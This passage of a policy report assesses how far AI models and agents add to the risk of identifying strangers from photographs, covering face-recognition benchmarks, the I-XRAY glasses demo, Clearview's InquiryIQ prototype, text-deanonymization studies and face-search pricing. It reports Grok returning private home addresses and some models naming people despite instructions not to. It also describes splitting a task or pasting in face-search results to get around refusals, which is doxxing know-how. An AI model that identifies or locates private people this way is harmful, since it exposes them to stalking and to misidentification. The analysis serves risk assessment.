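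Other models did better on a set of 14 East Asian men that included most of the same people. Three sizes of Qwen3-VL, from the Chinese company Alibaba, recognised ten or eleven of them in at least one of the four pictures. Of two sizes of Gemma 3, the smaller recognised ten and the larger eight.

An older test, *FaceXBench* by Narayan, VS and Patel (2025), shows a clearer benefit from model size. It includes multiple-choice questions about celebrities' names, with four options each. LLaVA-OneVision's score on these questions rose from 37 per cent at half a billion parameters to 50 per cent at 7 billion and 66 per cent at 72 billion. Qwen2-VL's rose from 56 per cent at 7 billion to 69 per cent at 72 billion. Choosing among four names is far easier than producing one unaided, so these scores would overstate what the man on the train could get from the same models.

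The closed models are harder to judge because refusals hide their ability. In *FaceXBench*, GPT-4o got 28 per cent of the celebrity questions right, about the same as random guessing, but 78 per cent of the questions that asked it to match clear pictures of faces. Narayan and colleagues marked refusals as wrong, and found that GPT-4o often declined to answer questions about age, gender and race for safety reasons. OpenAI had also trained its models to refuse to identify people, so the low celebrity score is probably a result of that training and not of poor recognition.

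*MMPB* (2025), a benchmark for personalised assistants, reports that GPT-4o replied "Unknown" when asked whether a person was in a picture, even after being given a labelled picture of the same person. When asked why, it cited safety rules and European law. That explanation is plausible, but a model's account of its own behaviour isn't good evidence of the cause.

OpenAI's published scores for o3 and o4-mini have a related limit, because they measure how reliably the models refused to name people. A model that could name thousands of people and one that could name nobody could both get a perfect score. The difference matters whenever a refusal fails or the developer lifts the restriction.

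### Comparing two faces

In most published face tests, the model judges whether two photographs show the same person, without naming anyone. This task, called verification, measures how well a model can tell unfamiliar faces apart, but not how many people it could name.

*Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) compares open-weight models with dedicated face recognition software. The researchers gave each model 6,000 pairs of face images from each of several standard datasets and asked whether both images showed the same person. Half the pairs did, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Of the open-weight models, Qwen2-VL-7B had the highest average score.

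| Pictures compared (dataset) | Qwen2-VL-7B | Dedicated model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web photographs (LFW) | 93.3% | 99.8% |
| Same person at different ages (CALFW) | 72.0% | 95.5% |
| Same person 30 years apart (AgeDB) | 66.0% | 98.3% |
| Different angles (CPLFW) | 75.3% | 92.1% |
| Both from the front (CFP-FF) | 93.1% | 99.99% |
| Front and profile (CFP-FP) | 86.9% | 98.3% |
| Average | 81.1% | 97.3% |

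The gap between dedicated software and chatbots is widest when the pictures were taken many years apart. If a former partner had only old photographs, the dedicated software would still match most of them, while the chatbot would often fail. Larger models weren't reliably better. Qwen2.5-VL scored lower with 32 billion parameters than with 7 billion, and InternVL3 barely improved between 8 and 38 billion.

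Even these scores may overstate how well the models compare strangers' faces. The two CFP datasets consist of celebrities, and Shahgir and colleagues found that models match faces better when they can name them. When asked to match a face to one of four others, Qwen3-VL-8B was right about 84 per cent of the time for celebrities it recognised and 66 per cent for invented faces. Some of its success may therefore come from recognising people it learned about in training, which would not help with a private person.

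Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) set a stricter test in a second Idiap study, *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*. They asked nine open-weight models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to rate from 0 to 100 how likely two faces were to belong to the same person. They dropped one model that gave only two different scores. For the other eight, they reported the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of different-person pairs wrongly accepted equals the share of same-person pairs wrongly rejected. Guessing gives a rate of about 50 per cent.

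The IJB-C dataset provides an average of about 20 pictures or video frames for each side of a comparison. On it, the error rate was 5.1 per cent for FaceLLM-8B, which its developers had tuned for faces, 8.5 per cent for Qwen2-VL-7B, and 33.7 per cent for the weakest model. On RFW, which has far fewer pictures per comparison, the rates rose to 29.5 per cent for FaceLLM-8B and 34.4 per cent for Qwen2-VL-7B. Öztürk and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of pictures, since averaging many scores cancels some of the errors. A user with a single snapshot is closer to the RFW conditions.

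The study also tested the models at a false match rate of 0.1 per cent. Some models gave such coarse scores that no threshold could achieve that rate. According to the study's text, four models reached it on IJB-C, though the results give figures for five, and the best of these accepted only 26 per cent of the genuine pairs. Even 0.1 per cent would be far too high for open search, because searching a gallery of 3.5 billion templates would return about 3.5 million wrong faces.

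The models would also be too slow to search a large gallery. Each needed about 20 days on a high-end processor to make 10,000 comparisons, or nearly three minutes per comparison, although one comparison could involve many pairs of pictures. A face search service compares stored templates with simple arithmetic. An assistant searching a large gallery would therefore use ordinary face recognition software for the matching and the language model only for reading and reporting.

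### Differences between groups

The models are less accurate for some groups than others, but the pattern varies between tests. RFW sorts people into four groups, which it labels African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. In the yes-or-no study, Qwen2-VL-7B was right about 76.7 per cent of Caucasian pairs and 60.4 per cent of African pairs. The dedicated software was right about 99.3 and 98.3 per cent. Seven of the eight general models tested on RFW did worst on the African group.

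Öztürk and colleagues also found the highest error rates for the African group on RFW, in all eight models. FaceLLM-8B had an equal error rate of 35.3 per cent for that group and 21.2 per cent for the Asian group. But on IJB-C, five of the eight models did worst on Caucasian faces. Differences between men and women were generally smaller than those between ethnic groups. The researchers also warn that an inaccurate model can look fair, since one that guesses makes about as many mistakes for every group.

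There is only weak evidence that models name people from some groups more reliably than others. Shahgir and colleagues chose East Asian men for their main experiment because, in early trials, the models had recognised them more consistently than other groups, such as African men. The difference could reflect how often the celebrities appear in captioned pictures, how well the models distinguish their faces, or both. If models are less likely to recognise famous Africans, those people are slightly better protected from being identified, but they may also be more likely to be given someone else's name.

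### What parametric recognition adds to the risk

These tests have large gaps. Most use open-weight models, many of them small and from 2024 or 2025, and most test verification. They also rely heavily on celebrities and on web photographs that researchers had already collected, so they don't measure how often a current closed model could name a private person if its developer removed the refusals. They still support different conclusions about different groups of people.

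For famous people the ability is real but adds little, because others could usually name them anyway.

It is unclear whether a model could name people who have only a few dozen captioned pictures. CLIP retained something about many of them, but much less than it would need to name them from one snapshot without a shortlist. PimEyes would usually be better for identifying them, because it can easily find people with that many captioned pictures on the open web. The exceptions are people whose pictures have since been taken down and people whose pictures are only on social media, which PimEyes excludes but a company such as Meta might use for training.

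For everyone else, a model today will most likely give no name or a wrong one, and a wrong name can do harm. A stalker who could already use PimEyes would gain almost nothing by asking a model without search tools to identify the woman on the train. Refusals by such an assistant therefore prevent few correct identifications of private people, but they may prevent many false accusations.

Larger models could change this. The multiple-choice scores rose with size, and among the CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, the attack worked best on the largest. Far more people have five captioned pictures online than have fifty, so even a modest fall in the number a model needs could make many more people identifiable. Training data probably matters too, since InternVL3.5-14B failed to recognise Messi while a version of Qwen3-VL with 2 billion parameters recognised ten of its 14 celebrities. A model relying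 on its weights still couldn't name someone whose name never appears beside her face, though an agent with a face search tool perhaps could.

Developers are best placed to notice such a change, because they can test a new model on volunteers' photographs before they train it to refuse.

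## What AI agents add when they use face search tools

An assistant can find out who someone is without recognising her face. An agent with a web browser could send her photograph to a face search service, which would compare the faces. The agent could then open the pages that come back, work out a name from them and look her up, all of which PimEyes leaves to its customers.

Today the man on the train would have to do most of that work himself.

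| Stage | His own work | What an agent could take over | What would still limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | Finding a service, paying, uploading the picture | The upload, once he has an account | Whose pictures the service holds |
| Reading the results | Opening links, setting lookalikes aside | Reading dozens of pages in minutes | Dead pages and logins |
| Settling on a name | Noticing that a maiden name and a married name belong to one woman | Comparing jobs, towns and dates across pages | Pages that name nobody |
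| Looking her up | Searching for her employer, address and relatives | The same searches | Common names, old records |

Only the first stage involves comparing faces, and PimEyes automated that years before chatbots could read a web page. No agent can use PimEyes to find someone whose face is not in the index. The agent mainly saves labour at the later stages. It might also not need face search if the picture shows a conference badge or a race number.

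### I-XRAY

Two Harvard students joined these stages into a working system in 2024. *I-XRAY* (Nguyen and Ardayfio, 2024) lists the system's parts and the year each became available: face search engines in 2017, large language models in 2022, and camera glasses that look almost like ordinary ones in 2023. The glasses, a pair of Ray-Ban Metas, took the picture. A face search engine returned links to pages with matching faces, and a language model extracted personal details from those pages. PimEyes was the most effective face search engine in the students' tests.

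The system then used other sources. According to 404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses*, it could automatically find a person's name, phone number and home address from their face. Engadget's *Students used Meta's smart glasses to automatically dox strangers via Instagram streams* also lists details of family members and partial Social Security numbers. The New York Sun's *Dark Side of 'Smart' Glasses* reported that, in a demonstration, the students walked up to strangers and quickly obtained their names, addresses, work histories and information about their parents.

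The I-XRAY demonstration shows that the parts could work together, but not how often they did, since inventors choose what to put in a video. LISNews' *Meta smart glasses can be used to dox anyone in seconds* reported one known failure, in which I-XRAY could not identify Joseph Cox, a 404 Media reporter, because he had opted out of PimEyes.

The students did not release their code. According to Proton, a company that sells privacy software, they wanted to draw attention to what strangers could already find out and persuade people to opt out of face search engines. They tried to remove identifying details from their video, but at least one person in it was still easy to identify, according to LISNews. Withholding the code probably delayed imitators only a little, because anyone could get the main parts and the students had described how those parts fitted together.

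Nguyen and Ardayfio wrote that I-XRAY would be "just as dangerous" if smart glasses did not exist. A hidden camera or a discreet phone picture would have worked too. The language model mattered more, because it read the pages that a person would otherwise have had to read. If Nguyen and Ardayfio are right, the same process would still work with a phone even if Meta kept face identification out of its glasses.

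### InquiryIQ

Clearview AI has built but not released a similar tool for investigators. WIRED revealed the prototype, InquiryIQ, in 2026. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* describes WIRED's findings alongside Clearview's patents and federal contracts. After a police user runs a face search, InquiryIQ can take information from the results, search the web, open pages, and run Clearview's face recognition on other photographs it finds. It creates a "Candidate Graph" of people who might be the person in the picture or might know them. It also gathers details about the person, including their possible home and workplace, contact information, other names, social media profiles and any arrest records.

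Clearview told WIRED that the tool was an internal prototype it had never pitched or shipped to customers, and that no police force had used it. The company said it had no current plans to release the tool in its present form, which does not rule out releasing a different version.

The prototype differs from the service Clearview used to describe. In April 2022 the company said its platform supplied pictures and links, not names, addresses or dates of birth, and that following the links was "up to the investigator". But in February 2022 it had received a patent on a system that could retrieve a person's stored name, address and telephone number after a likely match. The patent listed "face-based background checks" as one use.

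InquiryIQ could widen a search as well as speed it up. Suppose a detective finds a picture of a suspect at a barbecue with six other people. He might research one or two of them if he had a reason to. An agent could search all six faces with almost no extra effort, and the pictures it found would contain more faces it could search. A consumer agent with the same design could look up the friends of the woman on the train, even though her admirer had never thought to.

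Clearview calls the tool an "analyst assistant" that would cut repetitive research. According to Gulf News' *Clearview tests tool that can find possible addresses, employers, aliases, social accounts*, the company also argues that automation could leave clearer records of how investigators found information. That is plausible, since software can log every page it opens and a detective may not. But Biometric Update points out that a meaningful audit might need to cover the sources searched, the extra faces compared, and the identities the agent rejected. Defendants would also need access to that record.

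The interface displays a warning that the information may be wrong, and investigators must attest that they have checked it independently. This safeguard depends on how carefully they check a profile that already looks complete. Officers who receive a finished profile may have to repeat much of the work to find weak links they would have noticed if they had built the identification themselves, which would cancel out the time saved.

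InquiryIQ would do little to help Clearview's customers identify someone from a single picture, because they already have one of the best face search tools available. It would let them investigate more people, and each one more fully. US Customs and Border Protection sought 15 Clearview licences in February 2026 for Border Patrol intelligence staff, partly to support "strategic counter-network analysis". There is no public evidence that the agency has received InquiryIQ. Clearview already lets investigators save a face and get an alert when a new picture of that person appears. If the company connected those alerts to an agent, each new picture could start another round of research without anyone asking for it.

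### What identification costs when the clues are text

Researchers have measured how much an agent's labour costs in a related task, identifying who wrote anonymous text. Much of the work after the first search is similar in both tasks, but the results don't show how well agents identify faces.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, began with 338 Hacker News users whose identities were known because they had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They had a language model summarise each user's posts and strip out names, handles and links. They then asked an agent with web search to identify each user from the summary. The agent named 226 users correctly (67 per cent) and 25 wrongly. In nearly all the other cases it gave no name.

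Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct name. The researchers also tested the agent on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. Of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, the agent apparently identified nine, got two wrong and named nobody for the rest. The researchers judged these matches themselves because Anthropic had not published the scientists' names.

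People who link to their LinkedIn profiles are probably careless about anonymity, and Lermen and colleagues say that most pseudonymous accounts would be much harder to identify. The price is more likely than the success rate to hold for other targets.

They estimate that the agent did in minutes what could take a dedicated investigator hours. At the $50 an hour that Bankston and Soltani allowed for a federal agent, two hours of work would cost $100, or 25 to 100 times as much as an attempt by the AI agent. Automated identification from text would therefore fail Bankston and Soltani's tenfold test by a wide margin. The saving would be smaller for faces, because PimEyes has already automated the hardest part. If naming a stranger with PimEyes takes 20 minutes, the illustrative figure used earlier, the labour would cost about $17. An AI agent at $1 to $4 would be between 4 and 17 times cheaper,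 so it could pass or fail the test.

Another of their experiments works more like face search. They tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles with the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. They converted each profile into a list of numbers and ranked the accounts by cosine similarity, much as a face search system ranks faces. When they set the threshold so that 99 per cent of the answers were correct, this ranking alone found 4.4 per cent of the accounts. They then had language models read the closest candidates and choose one or none, which raised the share found to 45.1 per cent at the same level of accuracy.

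An agent might improve face search in the same way, by reading the web pages where the closest matches appear and ruling out people who don't fit. If the man photographed the woman on a commuter train near Leeds, a lookalike who runs a dental practice in Perth is unlikely to be her. The improvement would probably be smaller than for text, because a snapshot may offer only a face, a place and a date to check against a candidate, while years of posts contain dozens of facts.

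Knowing when to give up matters most when the right person can't be found at all. Lermen and colleagues express this with a formula for precision, the share of the names given that are correct:

P = πt / (πt + πw + (1 − π)g)

Here π is the share of the people searched for who can be found. The system names a share t of these findable people correctly and a share w wrongly, and it also gives a name for a share g of the unfindable people. Suppose t is 50 per cent and w and g are both 5 per cent. If everyone can be found, 91 per cent of the names the system gives are right. If only one person in five can be found, the figure drops to 67 per cent, although the system is no worse. A test on volunteers with plenty of pictures online would therefore make an agent look more reliable than it would be for private people.

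A later study, *AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026), distinguishes between finding a person and recognising that they are the right answer. Wen and Li generated 822 interviews about work, each based on public facts about a real person who had taken questions on Reddit. They removed names and other direct identifiers, then told 15 configurations of current models to identify the speaker. The best five identified the speaker in 47.0 to 48.3 per cent of cases, with average times of 41 to 258 seconds. Two of the five used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash.

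When the right person was in the search results, the models gave the correct name 91 per cent of the time. But even the best configuration got the right person into its results for only 53 per cent of the interviews. If face search works similarly, the search index will limit agents more than their ability to read the results, and a better model will help little with people whom PimEyes or Clearview has missed. When the right name was in the results but a model failed to give it, the model named a specific wrong person 82 per cent of the time, rather than giving no name.

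Wen and Li found that the configurations identified 51 per cent of professors on average and 6 per cent of actors, counting only names that the models gave with high confidence. A professor's university, subject and publications together point to one person, while many actors share the same credits. Models that name faces from their weights do best with celebrities, so agents could expose a different group, less famous people with unusual jobs and a detailed public record. Many of them also have a portrait on a staff page, where a face search could find it.

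### From a name to an address

One mainstream assistant, Grok, has already carried out the last stage, finding strangers' addresses from their names. Harrison Dupré reports in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* that the technology site Futurism gave the free version of Grok the names of 33 people who were not public figures and asked for their addresses. Grok returned a correct, current home address for ten of them, an outdated one for seven and a correct work address for another four. It flatly declined only once. It often added unrequested phone numbers, email addresses and the names and addresses of relatives.

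ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined similar requests and cited privacy, as they did in Sherman's test. The difference therefore seems to be in what each company allows. xAI's terms of service prohibit violating a person's privacy, but Grok fulfilled the requests anyway. xAI did not reply to Futurism and may have changed Grok since.

In a dozen cases, Grok returned details of people other than the one Futurism was looking for. The reporters could tell the current addresses from the old and mistaken ones because they already knew the correct ones. A stalker without that knowledge might go to the home of a woman who had never met him.

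Harrison Dupré agrees that the information Grok finds is already in existing databases, but notes that these are crowded and hard to make sense of, and that Grok was remarkably efficient at checking them against social media, workplace websites and school records. An agent would save people the same kind of work with the results of a face search.

The success rates of the stages multiply. If a face search and an agent together correctly named 60 strangers in 100, and a chatbot then found current home addresses at the rate Grok did, the user would have the right address for about 18 of them. Some of the other 82 searches could still cause harm, because the user might visit a stranger's former neighbour, relative or namesake by mistake.

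### Where control could sit

Anthropic's rule against agents using facial recognition software and websites relies on the assistant to refuse. Lermen and colleagues doubt that such refusals can stop identification from text, because an attacker can split the job into summarising, searching and ranking, each of which looks innocent. Identification from faces is easier to prevent in one respect, because uploading a stranger's picture to a face search site is a single, conspicuous act that a developer can train a model not to perform.

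A user can get around such a refusal by running the face search himself and giving the agent only the pages it returned. Asking which person several web pages have in common looks much like ordinary research. The user would have to upload a picture and copy some links, but the agent would still do the reading for him. To prevent this, a developer would have to train the model to detect that the pages came from a face search, which might also block a journalist checking a source.

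Wen and Li told 12 model configurations not to identify anybody or help others to do so, then gave them 143 of the interviews. The instruction reduced the average share of correct identifications from 75 to 22 per cent, but its effect varied widely between models. GPT-5.6 Terra, at its highest reasoning setting, named nobody, while Llama 4 Maverick named somebody in 139 of the 143 cases.

In 37 per cent of the cases where the models withheld a name, the name was already in their search results, and in 58 per cent the answer still described the person, for instance by occupation, institution or field of research. When an agent works in the user's own browser, the user can read the withheld name if the agent leaves the pages open or the product displays its searches. A refusal protects the person better if it comes before the search. GPT-5.6 Terra came closer to this than most, since the right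 name appeared in its results in only 18 per cent of cases.

The face search service could also impose controls, such as blocking automated visitors, limiting searches per account, or requiring a live selfie and searching only for the customer's own face. These measures would apply to every agent that used the service, including open-weight models whose refusals users can remove. Opting out has the same advantage, as Cox's case showed, but people have to know that the service exists before they can opt out. Competitors such as FaceCheck.id would also have to adopt the measures, or agents would switch to those services. And a company that sells searches may prefer to build its own agent, as Clearview has done.

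A company that supplies its agent with a browser could also block known face search sites in the browser itself. The block would hold even if a user tricked the model into trying to open one. It would not affect people who ran an open-weight model with their own browser, and it would also stop people from using the agent to find copies of their own pictures and ask for their removal. For a hosted assistant with hundreds of millions of casual users, few of whom would set up an agent themselves, it may still be the easiest control to add.

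None of these experiments tested whether ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would operate a face search site if a user asked. The Harvard students wrote their own program, Futurism started from names, and both academic studies used text. Anthropic's policy lists what its agents may not do, which is weaker evidence than a record of what they did. Researchers could recruit volunteers whose photos are already in a face search service's database, ask each agent to identify them, and note where it stopped. They could then repeat the test with the search results supplied, and have people do the same task by hand with the same service. Comparing how many names the agents and the people found, and how long they took, would directly measure what the agent adds.

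## How much price and effort hold back misuse today

An agent could do the reading that follows a face search, but reading is only part of what a search now requires. Someone who wants a stranger's name must also know that face search services exist, choose one and usually pay. The argument that AI assistants would add little risk depends on face search already having little friction, meaning the money, time, skill and exposure that a task requires.

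### What the services charge

Anyone can use the four services below, and all of them allow some searches before payment.

| Service | What a free user gets | Cheapest way to pay | What payment adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PimEyes | Up to 5 searches a day, with blurred pictures | $29.99 a month | 75 searches a day, clear pictures, links |
| FaceCheck.ID | Searches with blurred previews | $6, in cryptocurrency | Clear results and links for 12 searches |
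| Lenso | 10 searches, with most results visible | $7.99 or $15.99 a month | Links for 50 results a month |
| FaceSearch | 2 searches, with the top results | $5 a week | 5 ordinary searches a week, all links |

PimEyes states its limits on its home page, *Face Recognition Search Engine and Reverse Image Search*, and Tools for Humans' *PimEyes review* gives its price. The FaceCheck.ID price comes from *About FaceCheck ID* in ToolJunction, a software directory. Lenso describes its free searches in its *FAQ* and its plans under *Pricing*. Reviewers disagree about the price of its cheapest plan, which is $7.99 according to TrustRadius' *lenso.ai* and $15.99 according to Fortunly. The newer service's terms are in FaceSearch's *Find where your face appears online*.

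PimEyes has become cheaper for heavy users and more expensive for occasional ones. In 2020 it sold a day's access for $9.99 and a month's for $14.69, according to Biometric Update's *Another facial recognition firm sees money in biometric mining*. By 2022 a month cost $29.99, according to The New York Times' *A face search engine anyone can use is alarmingly accurate* (2022), and the price has not changed since. The daily limit on the cheapest plan, which AI Tools Journal once listed as 25 searches, rose to 75 in November 2025, according to PimEyes' *News & Updates* (2025). A subscriber who used the whole allowance would now pay about 1.3 cents a search instead of 4. The man on the train, who wants only one name, would pay three times the 2020 price of a day's access, unless he used FaceCheck.ID or FaceSearch instead.

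FaceCheck.ID's *Reverse Image Search* and FaceSearch also offer to search social media, mugshots and lists of sex offenders, which PimEyes leaves out. An assistant that could search social media would therefore add less harm than a comparison with PimEyes alone suggests. How much less is uncertain, because FaceCheck.ID does not clearly list its sources, according to *FaceCheck.ID*, a guide to the site by the investigative group Bellingcat.

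PimEyes and Lenso each include ten alerts in their cheapest plans, so a subscriber can learn of a new picture without searching again. An assistant that answered a single question would not offer this. Blackburn objected that a stalker could receive such alerts about his victim.

New face-search services keep appearing. A company in Singapore announced one in March 2026 in the press release *Eyematch.ai Launches Facial Recognition Search Platform*. Other sites sell a narrower product to people who suspect their partners of cheating. Tinder does not let its users look up a particular person, but 404 Media's *Viral ‘Cheater Buster’ Sites Use Facial Recognition* confirmed that several sites could find someone's Tinder profile from a photograph of their face, along with their approximate location at different times. Paid creators promoted one of the sites in viral TikTok videos, which presumably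 showed some viewers who had never heard of PimEyes that they could search for a person by face.

### From a photograph to a name

Suppose the man on the train already knows about PimEyes. He uploads his picture, accepts the terms and, according to the company, gets results in less than five seconds. The pictures in the results are blurred, so he registers and pays. He then opens the links until he finds a name. Allyn found that this last step took little detective work.

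With FaceCheck.ID, he would spend $6 instead of $29.99 and wait 15 to 30 seconds for the results. But he would have to pay in cryptocurrency, and if he had never bought any, getting it might take longer than all the other steps combined. Paying that way would also keep the name of a face search service off his bank statement. With an assistant that named faces, he would ask one question in an app he already had, at no extra charge.

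The time a search takes is harder to estimate than its price. The Harvard students' system took less than two minutes, according to Biometric Update's *Pimeyes’ new tool will be able to search billions of faces* (2025), but software did the reading. A person working by hand might need two minutes if the first link leads to a staff page and an hour if most of the results are lookalikes. Registering and paying might add five or ten minutes.

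A man who used PimEyes to identify a woman he had photographed would have to register and pay just once. If he photographed another woman the following week, he would only need to upload the picture and read the results. Most of the expense and effort of using PimEyes comes before the first search, so they deter people from a first search much more than from a tenth.

### Ownership and safeguards

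Silverman surveyed nine facial recognition services in *How 9 facial recognition services handle images, disclose ownership, and more* (May 2025). Some would not say who owned them, one illustrated its customer testimonials with misleading photographs, and one was based in Iran.

It has not become much easier since then to find out who runs face search sites. Eyematch named its director and its company when it launched, but FaceCheck.ID identifies its operator only as "Tech Solutions" in Belize. A victim might not know whom to sue, or a detective whom to ask for a customer's records.

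PimEyes' main safeguard is to ask customers to confirm that they have a right to make the search, but it doesn't check. Helen Nissenbaum, a privacy scholar at Cornell University, told The New York Times that this was "absurd" unless customers also had to show identification. PimEyes' terms, which Blackburn quoted to the company, strictly prohibit searches for other people. But its home page advertises to private investigators, and few customers could need 75 searches a day for their own faces.

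PimEyes looks for suspicious patterns, and by June 2025 it had blocked more than 150 accounts for breaking its terms, according to Biometric Update. It also blocks visitors from 27 countries, including Iran, China and Russia, for fear that governments would use it against protesters. But in 2022 its owner, Gobronidze, gave more than 1,000 searches in a day as an example of activity that would get a user barred. The cheapest plan doesn't allow that many searches, and a stalker with one target would need far fewer.

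### Recorded misuse

NtechLab released the Russian app FindFace in 2016 as a way to photograph strangers and contact them on social media, and people soon used it for harassment, according to Biometric Update's *Iran’s authorities using NtechLab’s live facial recognition to crush dissent*. POGO reports that users unmasked and stalked sex workers and women who had appeared in pornography. Harassment like this usually becomes known because the harassers contact their victims or publish the names.

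A PimEyes customer did something similar more quietly. He told The New York Times in 2022, on condition of anonymity, that he used the site to find the real names of actresses in pornographic films and to look for explicit pictures of his Facebook friends. The newspaper learned of this because he told it, and his friends may still not know.

In 2023 a TikTok account with 90,000 followers identified people from their faces as entertainment. Its owner picked people who had appeared in other viral videos, or whom viewers had suggested, and ran screenshots of their faces through face search software. 404 Media's *The End of Privacy is a Taylor Swift Fan TikTok Account* found that the videos revealed people's full names, social media profiles and sometimes employers. One of those people told the reporter they had "felt a bit violated really". IAPP's *Social account uses facial recognition to dox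 other users* (2023) reports that the tool was PimEyes and that TikTok saw no breach of its rules. The owner deleted dozens of videos after the report, apparently by choice, according to 404 Media.

These cases came to light through publicity or a confession, and most misuse involves neither. A woman isn't notified when somebody uploads a photo of her face. If a man turns up at her door, she may never find out how he got her name, and the police may have no reason to ask.

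PimEyes' own count of misuse must also be far too low. Gobronidze told Allyn in 2023 that the company had intercepted only a few hundred cases, which he took as a sign that critics exaggerated the problem. The same month, Malwarebytes' *Face search engine PimEyes stops searches of children’s faces* (2023) put the site's traffic at about 118,000 searches a day, or roughly 43 million a year. If only one search in a thousand had a harmful purpose, that would be 43,000 a year. The true share is unknown, but software that looks for unusual patterns would probably miss a jealous man who made a single search, because only his motive would be unusual.

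Some evidence also suggests that people wanted something the existing product did not offer. In the month after the Harvard demonstration, PimEyes received 53 enquiries about connecting other software to its search engine, compared with seven in the previous year. Some may have come from legitimate businesses, but Gobronidze told Biometric Update that the incident had realised his worst fears, because other people had had similar ideas.

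### Opting out

Face search can hurt someone even if no stranger searches for her. In 2005, when the software engineer Cher Scarlett was 19 and short of money, she went to an audition for a pornographic film, which she found humiliating and abusive. She did not know explicit pictures from it were online until she tried PimEyes in 2022 and saw them among recent portraits of herself. By then she was well known for leading a workers' revolt at Apple, and she believed her opponents would have used the pictures against her.

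PimEyes offered to hide them, but only for subscribers to plans costing between $89.99 and $299.99 a month. Scarlett bought the most expensive one. "The only reason I need PimEyes is because PimEyes exists," she wrote in a post quoted by TRT World, and she called this extortion. Gobronidze rejected the accusation. He said the site also had a free tool for deleting results, though PimEyes did not advertise it prominently. The company later refunded her.

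She also used the free opt-out, which required a photograph of herself as a teenager and a scan of her identity document. PimEyes confirmed in early April that it had removed her results. A month later, with her permission, The New York Times searched for her face and got more than 100 results, including the explicit pictures. Gobronidze said that opting out blocks only pictures already in the index that closely resemble the submitted photograph. Anyone who wants to stay hidden must therefore repeat the request, with several photographs.

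Opt-outs sometimes work, as they did for the reporter whom I-XRAY failed to identify. But a woman hiding from a former partner would need to opt out of every service he might try. PimEyes requires government identification from her to opt out, as Blackburn pointed out, but none from him to search. Hiding from these services therefore takes more effort than using them to find someone.

She could instead try to get the pictures removed from the websites that published them, which would protect her from all the services at once. PimEyes says it handled nearly 582,000 such requests in roughly the first half of 2025 and succeeded with 58 per cent, which left about 246,000 pictures or pages in place.

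### The ClarityCheck exposure

A search can also expose the photograph the customer uploads. In August 2026 the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler disclosed that ClarityCheck, a people-search website, had left more than 9 million image files in online storage without a password. The site says it does not use facial recognition, but *9 million images of people's faces exposed by reverse lookup service* (Arntz, 2026) quotes its promise to "identify anyone in a photo". According to Clubic's *9 millions de photos exposées*, the pictures came from ClarityCheck's customers and were in folders named "faces" and "profiles".

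ClarityCheck requires customers to have permission from the people in the pictures. Fowler observed in PetaPixel's *Nine Million Photos of People's Faces Discovered in Exposed Database* (2026) that someone trying to identify a person may not have that permission. The woman on the train could have been in the exposed files because a man wanted to know her name. The files also included many pictures of children.

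*Reverse-lookup service exposed millions of photos of people’s faces* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports that ClarityCheck had told customers their searches were "private and secure", and that a second error had exposed email addresses and telephone numbers. The company's terms said it would delete images after 14 days, but Fowler found older ones, according to Information Security Buzz. ClarityCheck denied that the files had been publicly exposed, arguing that a visitor needed an address that search engines did not list. Fowler had found that address in the website's code. He had warned the company, but it did not restrict access until WIRED contacted it in July.

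Fowler does not claim that anyone else obtained the pictures, and 9 million files may show far fewer than 9 million people. Still, the case belongs in the baseline because people already bear this risk. An assistant might reduce it slightly if it drew customers away from careless companies and its developer had better security. The developer would hold a large store of strangers' faces, but it may already receive such photographs from users whose requests the assistant refuses.

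### Whether the remaining friction matters

Six dollars is a small obstacle, and someone who uses a free Lenso search may pay nothing. New companies also seem to think there are customers to win. On this evidence, price and effort do almost nothing to stop a determined stalker who knows where to look.

But few people seem to use these services. Gobronidze said in 2022 that PimEyes had tens of thousands of subscribers. PimEyes now claims more than 500,000 users in one place on its home page and "millions" in others, without saying whether they pay. Gobronidze also said that most of the company's income came from subscribers who wanted help removing pictures, which suggests that many customers are looking for themselves. So the number who pay to identify strangers may be much smaller than the number of subscribers.

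Some people don't use face search because they have never heard of it, and others are put off by the price or the effort. An assistant that named faces would remove these obstacles. Many more people may have no wish to identify a stranger, and they would not start just because a new tool made it easy. Even accurate subscriber counts don't show how large each group is, so a small user base does not prove that lack of awareness, price or effort is what keeps people away.

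PimEyes and its rivals have better evidence. They could count how many visitors upload a face, see the blurred results and leave without paying. If most do, the charge stops many searches that people had already tried to make, though some of those visitors may go on to a cheaper service. If Lenso's cheapest plan did move between $7.99 and $15.99, comparing its subscriber numbers before and after would also show how much a few dollars matters to customers. The companies would still have to estimate how many customers were searching for other people, perhaps by asking a sample of customers to verify their own faces.

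Police records could show more about the people who do the most harm if officers investigating stalking noted whether the offender used face search, which service he chose, whether he paid and how long he had been a customer before the offence. If most offenders had subscribed for months, an assistant's refusal would probably have delayed them little. If most had used a free search within an hour of seeing the victim, small obstacles probably already stop others like them, and an assistant that removed those obstacles would add victims.

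## How many more misuses a mass-market assistant would cause

Few people seem to pay for face search, while more than a billion use ChatGPT every week. If ChatGPT identified strangers from photos, anyone estimating the added harm would have to separate new misusers from those who had only switched from PimEyes.

### The formula

The harm that an assistant adds in a week can be written as:

H = M(1 − s)h + E − R

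- H is the added harm, in whatever unit the analyst chooses.
- M is the number of misuses that people make with the assistant that week.
- s is the substitution rate, the share of M that would have happened anyway.
- h is the average harm of a misuse that would not have happened otherwise.
- E is the harm from wrong names, including those that honest users receive.
- R is the harm avoided when misusers leave a worse tool for the assistant.

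If the sM misuses that would have happened anyway do an average harm of h₁ with the assistant, instead of h₀ with the old tool, then R = sM(h₀ − h₁). R is positive if the assistant's developer catches abusers whom PimEyes would miss, but if the assistant also finds the victim's address and friends, R is negative and increases H. The formula leaves out people who use PimEyes more, or go out less, because a mainstream launch has made face identification seem normal.

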